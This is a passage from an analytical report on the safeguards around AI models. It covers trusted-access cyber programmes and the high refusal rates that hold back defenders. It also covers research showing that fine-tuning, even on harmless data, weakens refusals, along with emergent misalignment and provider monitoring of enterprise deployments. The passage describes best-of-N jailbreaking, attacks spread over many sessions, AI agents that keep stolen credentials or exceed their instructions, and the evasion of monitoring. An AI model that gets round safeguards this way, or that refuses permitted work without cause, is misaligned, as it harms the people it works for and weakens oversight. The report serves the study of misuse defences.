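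Trusted access can hold back defenders who aren't in the programme. Axios reported that many of them were facing high refusal rates, and Anthropic admits it deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker using an open-weight model doesn't face these refusals. Providers can reply that their public models still review code and help patch known flaws, and that Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. People outside the programme also benefit when Mozilla fixes Firefox, but a hospital with its own badly written booking system has to find that system's flaws itself.

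The programmes also let private companies decide who gets the less restricted models. OpenAI wrote in April that it would use "clear, objective criteria" and that it wasn't appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Yet it now also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, which is largely a matter of judgement. Mistakes can be hard to undo. In August, members complained in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that a technical fault had removed their approved access. One said that OpenAI had asked him to verify again and then found him ineligible. OpenAI apologised for an error that had disrupted access, but said that members who reapplied might not get it back.

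Somebody has to decide who gets a dangerous tool. A company would be more acceptable in that role if it published its criteria and rejection rates and offered independent appeals. Government control isn't necessarily fairer. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that in June officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Small organisations face the highest barriers. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if she develops exploits for a living. A small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor public credit for finding a flaw can qualify only if it has been in business for at least a year and employs two certified testers. Bigger firms can meet such conditions more easily, and OpenAI lets some, such as IBM and Cisco, put its restricted cyber models into products they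 sell.

Both companies offer help with costs. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites non-profits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to seek subsidised access. Credits don't help a firm that fails the eligibility test, though. Products like Claude Security may help more, because a small company that can afford the business plan can benefit from the restricted model without qualifying for direct access.

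## What happens to safeguards when a customer fine-tunes a model?

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, even when the customer's training data is harmless, but the size of the effect varies widely. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to harmful requests received the most harmful rating 5.5% of the time before tuning and 31.8% after. A 2026 study of models tuned for medicine, law and finance found that compliance with harmful requests rose by only about 3 percentage points on average. Classifiers keep working after a model is tuned. By late 2026, the big providers let customers tune few of their strongest models. These are laboratory measurements, so they don't show how much misuse has followed.

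### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers again, or adds a small set of new ones, to make answers like those in the customer's examples more likely. A law firm's examples might contain thousands of helpful answers about contracts and no refusals. Nothing in that training rewards the model for refusing to help with fraud, so changes that improve its contract work can undo some of its training to refuse.

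Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the new content in fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals or whether any further training would do so. They had a small Llama model answer ordinary questions from two public datasets. Training the model on its own answers weakened its refusals far less than training it on answers written by people. This suggests that most of the damage comes from teaching the model something new, which is what customers fine-tune models to do.

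The original refusals may survive in part. Researchers can represent a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, and the average list for harmful requests differs from the average for harmless ones in a consistent direction. Moving the state further in that direction makes a refusal more likely. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, used this to repair tuned models without training them again. They took the direction *r* from the original model and changed the tuned model's weights so that an internal state *h* becomes:

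> h′ = h + βr

β is larger when the state more closely resembles those that harmful requests produce. It should be large for a request to forge a prescription and close to zero for a question about dosage.

In a test on a medical version of Llama 2, a simpler form of the repair cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. Before the repair, the model refused all 100 harmful requests when researchers made them directly, so a basic safety test would have missed the weakness. The comparison didn't include the original Llama 2, so it doesn't show how much of the 31% came from the medical tuning.

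### How much do refusals weaken?

The best-known evidence is now three years old. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on public collections of everyday instructions. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received a 5.

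| Model | Training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fraser and colleagues found the same pattern with newer small models. They trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved 150 versions along the way, counting those trained on answers the models wrote themselves. In every case, training on the ordinary data substantially increased the share of 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. But the random seed also had a large effect. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A company that fine-tunes a model once and tests it once could easily get a misleading result.

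Counts of lost refusals can overstate the harm, because a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful. One of the tuned Llama models technically complied with a request for hate speech but produced something essentially harmless.

Alpaca and Dolly cover many kinds of tasks, whereas a hospital or bank would usually train on narrower data. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data in a total of 216 runs. For the models that already had safety training, compliance with 200 harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for a Gemma model tuned on healthcare data.

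Paramkusham may have found a smaller effect because the training data included many exam questions and labelling tasks, which do little to teach a model to do whatever a user asks. The studies also used different models and scoring methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Paramkusham's scoring software looked for phrases like "I'm sorry, but" and at first missed refusals with curly apostrophes, which made one model's safety appear to collapse.

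Medical tuning has had mixed results:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models became consistently safer after medical tuning, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

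So a customer who fine-tunes a model can keep it safe, but can't assume that the original safeguards have survived. None of these studies tested the strongest models that customers can fine-tune today, whose safeguards may be more or less likely to survive.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects not covered in the fine-tuning data. Fraser and colleagues describe a study in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. This goes beyond a loss of refusals, because the model may give a bad answer to an innocent question.

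The misbehaviour is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which may help explain how the misbehaviour spreads. The model's internal activity before the narrow training also partly predicted how well it would behave on each test question afterwards.

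The finding means that a test limited to the customer's own field could miss a serious change, so a provider would have to ask a tuned coding model about much more than code. Insecure code is hardly typical business data, though, and a bank's customer service records might not have the same effect.

Researchers have also shown that people who set out to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it can succeed.

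### What classifiers can still catch

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change its classifiers, which are separate systems, but a model that complies more often produces more harmful answers for them to block. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a classifier blocks 80% of the worst answers. At the Alpaca rates, the model would produce about 55 of those answers before tuning and 318 after it, so about 11 and 64 would get through. The classifier would have to block nearly 97% to bring the number back down to 11. If the customer were allowed to switch the classifier off and did so, all 318 would get through.

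A classifier also catches only what its developer built it to recognise. Microsoft says its default filters cover risks including hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary tuning consistently weakened refusals more in other areas, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. In those areas, a customer's system may depend more heavily on these weakened refusals and on any monitoring the provider still does.

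### How providers check customers' training

Microsoft publishes one of the clearer accounts of its checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes two stages:

1. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails.
2. After training, software holds simulated conversations with the tuned model. If the model produces too much harmful content in the same categories, the customer can't deploy it.

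Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have permission to loosen the filters on a finished model. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft for help after its scan found 70 violent examples in her organisation's data. The organisation needed those examples to train a classifier, and it already had approval to change its content filters. This is another example of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because the scan stopped a customer that Microsoft had already decided to trust.

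OpenAI runs similar checks and has had similar complaints. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer said that OpenAI had rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. Another customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed OpenAI's tests after training on data that had passed before. OpenAI said it had released an update to keep this from happening again.

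Scanning training data has a more basic limit, which is that data that looks harmless can also weaken refusals, as Alpaca and Dolly did. Testing the finished model is more useful because it can detect weakened refusals whatever the cause. But Microsoft's tests cover the same four categories as its scan, so a model that had become more willing to write malware or plan a fraud could pass.

Providers could also add refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning, and doubling the number of examples didn't help. Paramkusham tried something similar, but compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 9.6 points. This may be because Paramkusham used preferred replies from a general conversation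 dataset, whereas Qi and colleagues used explicit refusals.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, but its example scores the model's fluency. A customer needs a different test to check whether its tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

A safety test before release is especially important for AWS's customised Nova models, because AWS doesn't store their traffic and so has less chance of noticing a problem later.

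### Which strong models can customers still tune?

Limiting which models customers can tune is a blunter control, but it doesn't depend on detecting bad data or damaged refusals. By December 2026, customers of the four largest tuning services could choose from roughly these models:

| Provider | Main models open to tuning | Who can tune them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
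| Microsoft | GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o4-mini and some open-weight models | Microsoft restricts access to GPT-5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open-weight Gemma 4 models | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama models | Amazon Bedrock customers |

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that hadn't fine-tuned before, and in July it cut off those that hadn't recently used a tuned model. The remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January. It doesn't cite safety as the reason in its timetable, and a customer in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

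Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-5 as a private preview, and in May 2026 Microsoft moved GPT-5 to "gated GA", a general release with restricted access. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and is due to retire it from its own API on 11 December.

Google offers the strongest recent model of the four, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it released in May 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes the model as having "near-Pro intelligence". Customers can train it on example answers or by *reinforcement*, in which the model tries many answers and the customer's own scoring rule rewards the better ones. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite for this method, but no Pro model.

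Amazon sells much stronger models than the ones it lets customers fine-tune. AWS's *Models at a glance* includes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. Microsoft's list dates from May 2026 and Amazon's from July, so either company may have added models since.

These limits reduce the harm that a tuned model with weak refusals could do, because an older or smaller model generally gives an attacker less help. Some risk remains, particularly with a model as capable as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The limits also burden legitimate customers, since a hospital that needs its own tuned model may have to settle for a weaker one.

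### Customer tuning and provider tuning

OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber itself and deliberately loosened its refusals in one area for vetted users. When a bank tunes a model to answer questions about mortgages, any weakening of refusals is accidental, and the bank and the provider may not know which refusals were affected. If the bank puts the model on its website, they may not know who the users are either.

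A cyber model tuned by the provider is more dangerous in the hands of a capable attacker, but the provider knows to guard it. The mortgage assistant is probably weaker and may have classifiers around it, but nobody may think to check whether, after fine-tuning, it will help a stranger write a fraudulent email. Chhabra and colleagues' repair might suit such a case because the bank wouldn't need to collect its own safety data.

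### Has hosted fine-tuning led to real misuse?

The experiments show that misuse through a hosted tuning service is possible, but not whether it has happened or how often. Researchers chose the models, wrote or collected the harmful requests, and counted the answers, so the results don't show how many of a bank's real users ask for help with fraud, or whether the answers enable them to commit it.

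Real cases could be hard to recognise because an investigator who found a harmful answer from a tuned model would need to run the same request on the original model to see whether tuning made a difference. Records may also be limited, since Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its safety evaluations, not the training data.

Deliberate misuse through hosted fine-tuning services may be uncommon because someone who wants a model without refusals can download an open-weight model and tune it privately, without an account, a data scan or a safety test. A hosted service becomes more attractive if it offers a much better model, so providers have a good reason not to offer fine-tuning on their strongest models.

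If fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's refusals and the customer's own users exploit this, the harm adds to N in the earlier formula, because it wouldn't exist without the custom model. Weaker refusals can also raise w, the harm per displaced case, if someone the provider blocked elsewhere finds the tuned model and gets more help from it. Providers could estimate how much tuning weakens refusals by running the same harmful requests on a sample of customers' models before and after tuning, and they could publish the change. They would still need evidence from real use to know how much harm followed.

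## Can providers detect misuse inside enterprise deployments?

Providers can detect some misuse, but what they can see depends on their privacy terms with each customer. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that scans an enterprise customer's prompts for patterns of misuse without letting the provider's staff read them. These systems should help when an outsider steals a customer's login, because the customer will want to stop the thief. They will probably help less when the customer is the one misusing the model. Neither company has published a detection rate.

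### Why providers look beyond single requests

Classifiers that judge each request separately can miss a pattern that spans several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

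Longer tasks make misuse harder to detect because an attacker can spread the work over more steps. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September study, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

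An invented example shows how much a longer view can add. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, who sends requests of a kind that attackers make twice as often as ordinary engineers do. If each request is independent evidence, then:

> odds of an attacker after n requests = starting odds × 2ⁿ

One such request raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to only 2 in 10,000, which is too low to justify blocking it. Ten requests raise the chance to about 9%, and 14 raise it to about 62%. But real requests aren't independent. An engineer testing her company's defences may ask a series of suspicious questions, so a real system would need more evidence than this.

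Attackers can also get past a filter with *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which they send hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of the variations and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 78% chance of getting at least one past it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this technique as a reason for storing prompts.

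### What zero data retention and cloud resale hide

Even under ordinary zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which it uses to enforce its usage policy. Those results could be enough to catch the attacker with 300 variations, who would trigger many flags. They wouldn't be enough in Houze's example if neither conversation triggered a classifier. Anthropic also couldn't review the conversations later, even if the victim reported the attack.

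Cloud resale can leave the developer with even less evidence of misuse. When Anthropic began selling Claude through Google's Vertex service, its terms (Anthropic (2024)) gave it usage data, such as the volume of a customer's usage, to check compliance with its policy, but that data excluded prompts and outputs. A sudden jump in volume might mean that someone had stolen a login, or that the customer had launched a popular product. Anthropic could question and suspend customers much as it could under its Bedrock terms, but it had little evidence to justify doing so.

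The cloud company may see more than the developer, but customers can negotiate limits on what it sees, too. As of July 2025, Microsoft filtered individual requests to the OpenAI models it sold and also looked for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model reviewed samples of suspicious material, and a Microsoft employee could review them if the model wasn't confident enough. If Microsoft confirmed abuse, it emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

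Customers with highly confidential data could apply for *modified abuse monitoring*, which removed human review. Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" as a result. Losing human review probably matters most in ambiguous cases, since those were the ones Microsoft passed to a person. For example, an automated reviewer may struggle to tell an authorised security test from a real attack. A later section covers how little Microsoft could see of an Israeli military deployment.

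### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring that all prompts and outputs for those models be kept for 30 days. Even business customers that already had zero data retention terms had to turn on retention to use the new models, though they could keep those terms for other models.

Anthropic held the data for customers who bought directly from it, while Amazon and Google held the data for customers who bought through them. By default, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted unflagged data after 30 days unless the law required otherwise. Its general policy allowed it to keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention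 Policies* (2026).

Many regulated businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That is probably too sweeping, since the EU law restricts storage but doesn't ban it. Customers gave Anthropic more practical objections. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Many firms must also limit who sees legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic wouldn't qualify.

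Some organisations did without Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", but considered it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

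### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to look for patterns across related interactions while still offering zero data retention. Prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

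The system is meant to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also looks for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by carrying on after being told to stop. When it finds something, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer can share the underlying conversations if it wants to appeal.

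The promise that staff won't see content has one exception. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September, but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. The paper matters because a system that scans text for misuse has to read that text at some point, even if no employee does. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between promising that employees can't see the text and promising that the provider's systems can't.

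In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discussed technologies that might bridge the gap. One is *confidential computing*, in which a processor works on data in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't inspect. Another is *remote attestation*, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of what software it is running. A customer could then release its key only to a scanner it had approved. Tetali acknowledged that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult. An update could, for instance, change what the scanner reports, so the customer would need to check each new version.

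### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and the temporary exemption mentioned earlier. It said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers and talked to every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

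Prompts and outputs must still be kept for 30 days, but customers can now keep them in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic had already advised customers on Amazon Bedrock to store their prompts privately and evaluate them. The new system adds automated monitoring of the stored traffic. It looks for users who are working on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for evidence that a customer's login details have leaked or that someone has stolen them.

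*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November. When the system finds a possible threat, it creates a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer can feed this alert into its existing security software. Its security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Who runs the monitoring depends on where the customer bought Claude. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves that company's environment, Pogorelec reported. Microsoft Foundry didn't yet support the system at launch. No provider's staff can review the conversations, and no provider may use them to train models or classifiers. This protects customers, but it also prevents Anthropic from training on an attack its system missed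 unless the customer shares it some other way.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a planned version | The customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
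| What the system looks for | Repeated jailbreaks, spying, extortion and other patterns | Probing of safeguards, coordinated accounts, disguised threats, agents exceeding instructions | Offensive cyber and biological work, stolen credentials, agents exceeding instructions |
| Who receives an alert | The provider's approved reviewers | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
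| Who can act | The provider | The customer and OpenAI | The customer first; Anthropic keeps its contractual power to suspend |

The last column describes a customer that chooses its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review, though customers can choose each separately. The name "zero data retention" can mislead because a copy of every conversation exists for 30 days, even though the provider retains nothing. Under the older arrangement, such a copy didn't necessarily exist.

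### When a thief uses a bank's login

Suppose a thief steals a bank engineer's credentials and spends a week using Fable to prepare an attack on one of the bank's suppliers. He spreads the work over 40 sessions, and each request looks like routine security testing.

Under ordinary zero data retention, the classifiers might flag nothing, and Anthropic would have no stored conversations to compare. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's systems could detect a change in how the account was used, and a reviewer could read the transcripts. But the reviewer would have to ask whether the bank had hired someone to test that supplier.

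With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes straight to the bank. Its security team can check whether the engineer was at work, where the login came from and whether anyone had authorised a test, and can cancel the credentials within minutes. The bank knows more about its staff than Anthropic does and has a strong incentive to act. Private Safety Processing should work about as well, since the bank also gets the full alert.

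This can still fail if nobody reads the alert in time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer now has to provide the staff to do this. A big bank has people watching for alerts all night, but a small software company might not open a weekend alert until Monday. A thief who has also broken into the company's cloud storage might be able to delete the alert before anyone reads it.

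Storing each customer's data separately could also make it harder to link attacks on several companies. If the thief used stolen logins from five banks, a provider holding all five sets of conversations could notice that they were parts of one project, while each bank would see only its own part. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement said whether its system can compare one customer's traffic with another's. OpenAI would at least receive five similar labels at about the same time.

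### When the customer is the misuser

Suppose a reputable security firm uses its own account to break into companies for those companies' competitors. The firm passed every check, and its managers know about the work.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards might detect the attacks as reliably as it detected the thief. But the alert would go to the firm's own security team, which could ignore it or report that the work was an authorised test. The alert could even help the firm avoid detection next time by showing which activities the system detects. OpenAI's system has the same weakness because its customers also receive full alerts.

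Even without the firm's cooperation, OpenAI would receive a category and a severity, perhaps "cyberattack" and "high", and it could suspend the account or ask for an explanation. A firm doing honest penetration tests might get the same two labels, so OpenAI would have to decide how hard to press a customer that declined to share its transcripts. It could ask for signed permission from the companies being tested, which a dishonest firm would have to forge.

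Anthropic's position is less clear. Its September announcement described flags going directly to customers and didn't mention a separate signal for Anthropic. If there isn't one, Anthropic mainly has these sources:

- the firm's own report about the alert
- results from the classifiers that check each request as it arrives, if Anthropic keeps them as it does under ordinary zero data retention
- how much the firm uses Claude, and for which models it pays
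- complaints from victims, or tips from other AI companies and the police

The classifier results are probably the most useful of these, but a well-planned attack may not trigger the classifiers. If the firm bought Claude through Bedrock, Amazon would run the monitoring and Anthropic might know even less. The 30-day rule was stronger in this case because an Anthropic reviewer could have read the flagged transcripts and seen the targets' names.

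Some misuse by approved customers might not trigger an alert. The signals Anthropic listed concern hacking, biology and stolen credentials. A government agency's use of Claude to compile files on members of a minority might not match any of them, though the list wasn't exhaustive. That kind of work can look like ordinary data analysis, as the surveillance cases in an earlier section showed.

If a single employee at the security firm was doing the hacking for extra money, however, an alert to the firm's security team would probably stop him, unless he worked on that team. Companies have monitored staff for this kind of *insider risk* for years, and Anthropic reported that customers wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. So alerts to the customer can reduce misuse by its staff, but are much less effective against misuse it has approved.

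In the earlier formula, alerting an honest customer quickly lowers w, the harm per case that moves into the custom channel. It does little to reduce the part of N that comes from customers who intended the harm themselves.

### How much do these systems catch?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much misuse these systems detect. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or published an independent audit of its system's design. By early December, Anthropic's system had been in public beta for less than two weeks, which left little time to gather results.

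The rate of false alerts matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a bank's staff and software run 50,000 Claude sessions a day, and the system wrongly flags one in 5,000. The bank would get ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If thieves got in twice a year and the system caught both, the security team would have to review about 1,800 false alerts for each real one. The team might start closing alerts without reading them properly.

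The 30-day window also limits what the systems can catch. If an attacker prepares in January and breaks in during April, the systems might never have data on the whole project at once. Keeping the data longer would help, but it would make the privacy problem worse.

Anthropic and OpenAI could measure this by staging attacks. With a customer's permission, testers could run a few dozen realistic projects through its account, some as thieves with stolen logins and some as staff doing legitimate security work. They would count how many attacks the system flagged, how long it took and how often it flagged the legitimate work. Running the same projects with only the request-by-request classifiers would show how much monitoring across requests adds. To test the second case, the customer's security team would have to pretend to ignore every alert, and the testers would see whether the provider ever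 found out.

### What privacy protects

Customers have good reasons to resist retention even if they trust the provider, because a court can demand stored data and a hacker can steal it. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Moving the logs to the customer's storage may not give the same protection, since neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain them there.

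Much of the information also belongs to people who never agreed to let an AI company see it, such as a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients. A retention rule exposes their information to catch a few misusers, though nearly all of them have nothing to do with misuse. The rule can also backfire, because a bank that won't accept Anthropic's monitoring may choose a rival model with less monitoring or none.

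These arguments are strong against letting a provider's staff read everything, but much weaker against sending the provider a category and a severity. A label such as "cyberattack, high" reveals almost nothing about a patient or a client, and it gives the provider a reason to question a customer who would rather not answer. For the most serious alerts, the provider and customer could agree in advance on an outside reviewer with whatever legal clearance the customer's industry requires. The reviewer would read the flagged transcripts inside the customer's systems and tell the provider only whether they showed misuse.

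## Do blocked users move to other people's accounts or to open models?

Some do, but in the best-documented cases blocked users moved to new accounts or to rival companies' models. There is also good evidence that attackers use stolen accounts and open-weight models, though little of it shows that they did so because of a restriction. Nobody has measured what share of blocked users move, so b and o in the earlier formula, the shares of blocked misuse that shift to custom access and to other suppliers, are unknown.

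### What happens when a crime gets harder to commit

Criminologists have studied for decades whether new locks, cameras and patrols just move crime somewhere else, which they call *displacement*. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations included 574 checks for side effects. About 26% found displacement, and about 27% found the opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also fell somewhere the project hadn't covered. For example, a burglar who hears about new cameras on one street may avoid the next street too, because he doesn't know where the cameras stop.

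Thirteen of the studies had enough data to work out the net effect on nearby areas. Where crime did move, the increase nearby was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it can't be used as a value for b or o. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

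The overall figures also hide a difference that matters for AI. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of the checks by what the offender might have changed:

| Possible change | Checks | Found displacement | Found benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

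Most of the favourable results come from checks on whether crime moved to another place. Of the other 300 checks, 84 (28%) found displacement and 52 (17%) found benefits. These less favourable figures are probably the fairer comparison, because a blocked AI user switches tools rather than moving to another area.

### Why blocked AI users might move more easily

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement, where blocked offenders turn to other opportunities, depends mainly on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and how close the next opportunity is. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has hired a guard. A user refused by one chatbot faces almost no such distance, because they can paste the same request into another within seconds and need no new skills.

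Whether blocked users move also depends on their motivation. Many of the people who asked Grok for bikini pictures were joining a craze, and few would have set up an image generator on their own computer. A spy agency or a fraud gang would go to much more trouble. The users who move may therefore be the ones who do the most harm. Suppose a restriction blocks 100 people, of whom 90 would each have done one unit of harm and 10 would each have done 20. If only those 10 move and they do as much harm as before, 90% of the blocked users have stopped, but 200 of the 290 units of harm (69%) remain.

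Companies that resell access to several AI models can also move many users at once. A reseller can switch all its customers from one model to another by changing a few lines of code, and the customers may not notice.

As with crime prevention, enforcement at one AI company can reduce misuse at another. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan propaganda campaign did so. But researchers can usually count burglaries on the next street, whereas an AI provider can't see a rival's logs or how someone uses a model on their own laptop. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that studies may undercount displacement when offenders move to places that supply no data, as is normally the case in AI.

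### Stolen keys and resold access

An *API key* is a code that lets a customer's software use the customer's account. In its September study, Anthropic described a criminal market for these keys. Thieves sell them to brokers, who supply resellers. The resellers offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when it runs out. A stolen key can be resold, and using it bills the owner for the computing and makes the thief's activity look like the owner's.

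In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took donor lists, membership records and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then published a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

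Anthropic doesn't say whether it had ever refused or banned this person under another account. Stolen keys are free and hide the user's identity, so an attacker might prefer them even if no provider had blocked them. The same reasons could explain why affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They came across AI keys while already inside their victims' systems.

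The kind of account stolen also matters. A key to a standard developer account hides the thief's identity and provides free computing, while a key to an account with its filters switched off also provides a more permissive model. Anthropic doesn't report how many stolen keys belonged to each kind of customer, so we can't tell from its cases how much misuse came through custom deployments.

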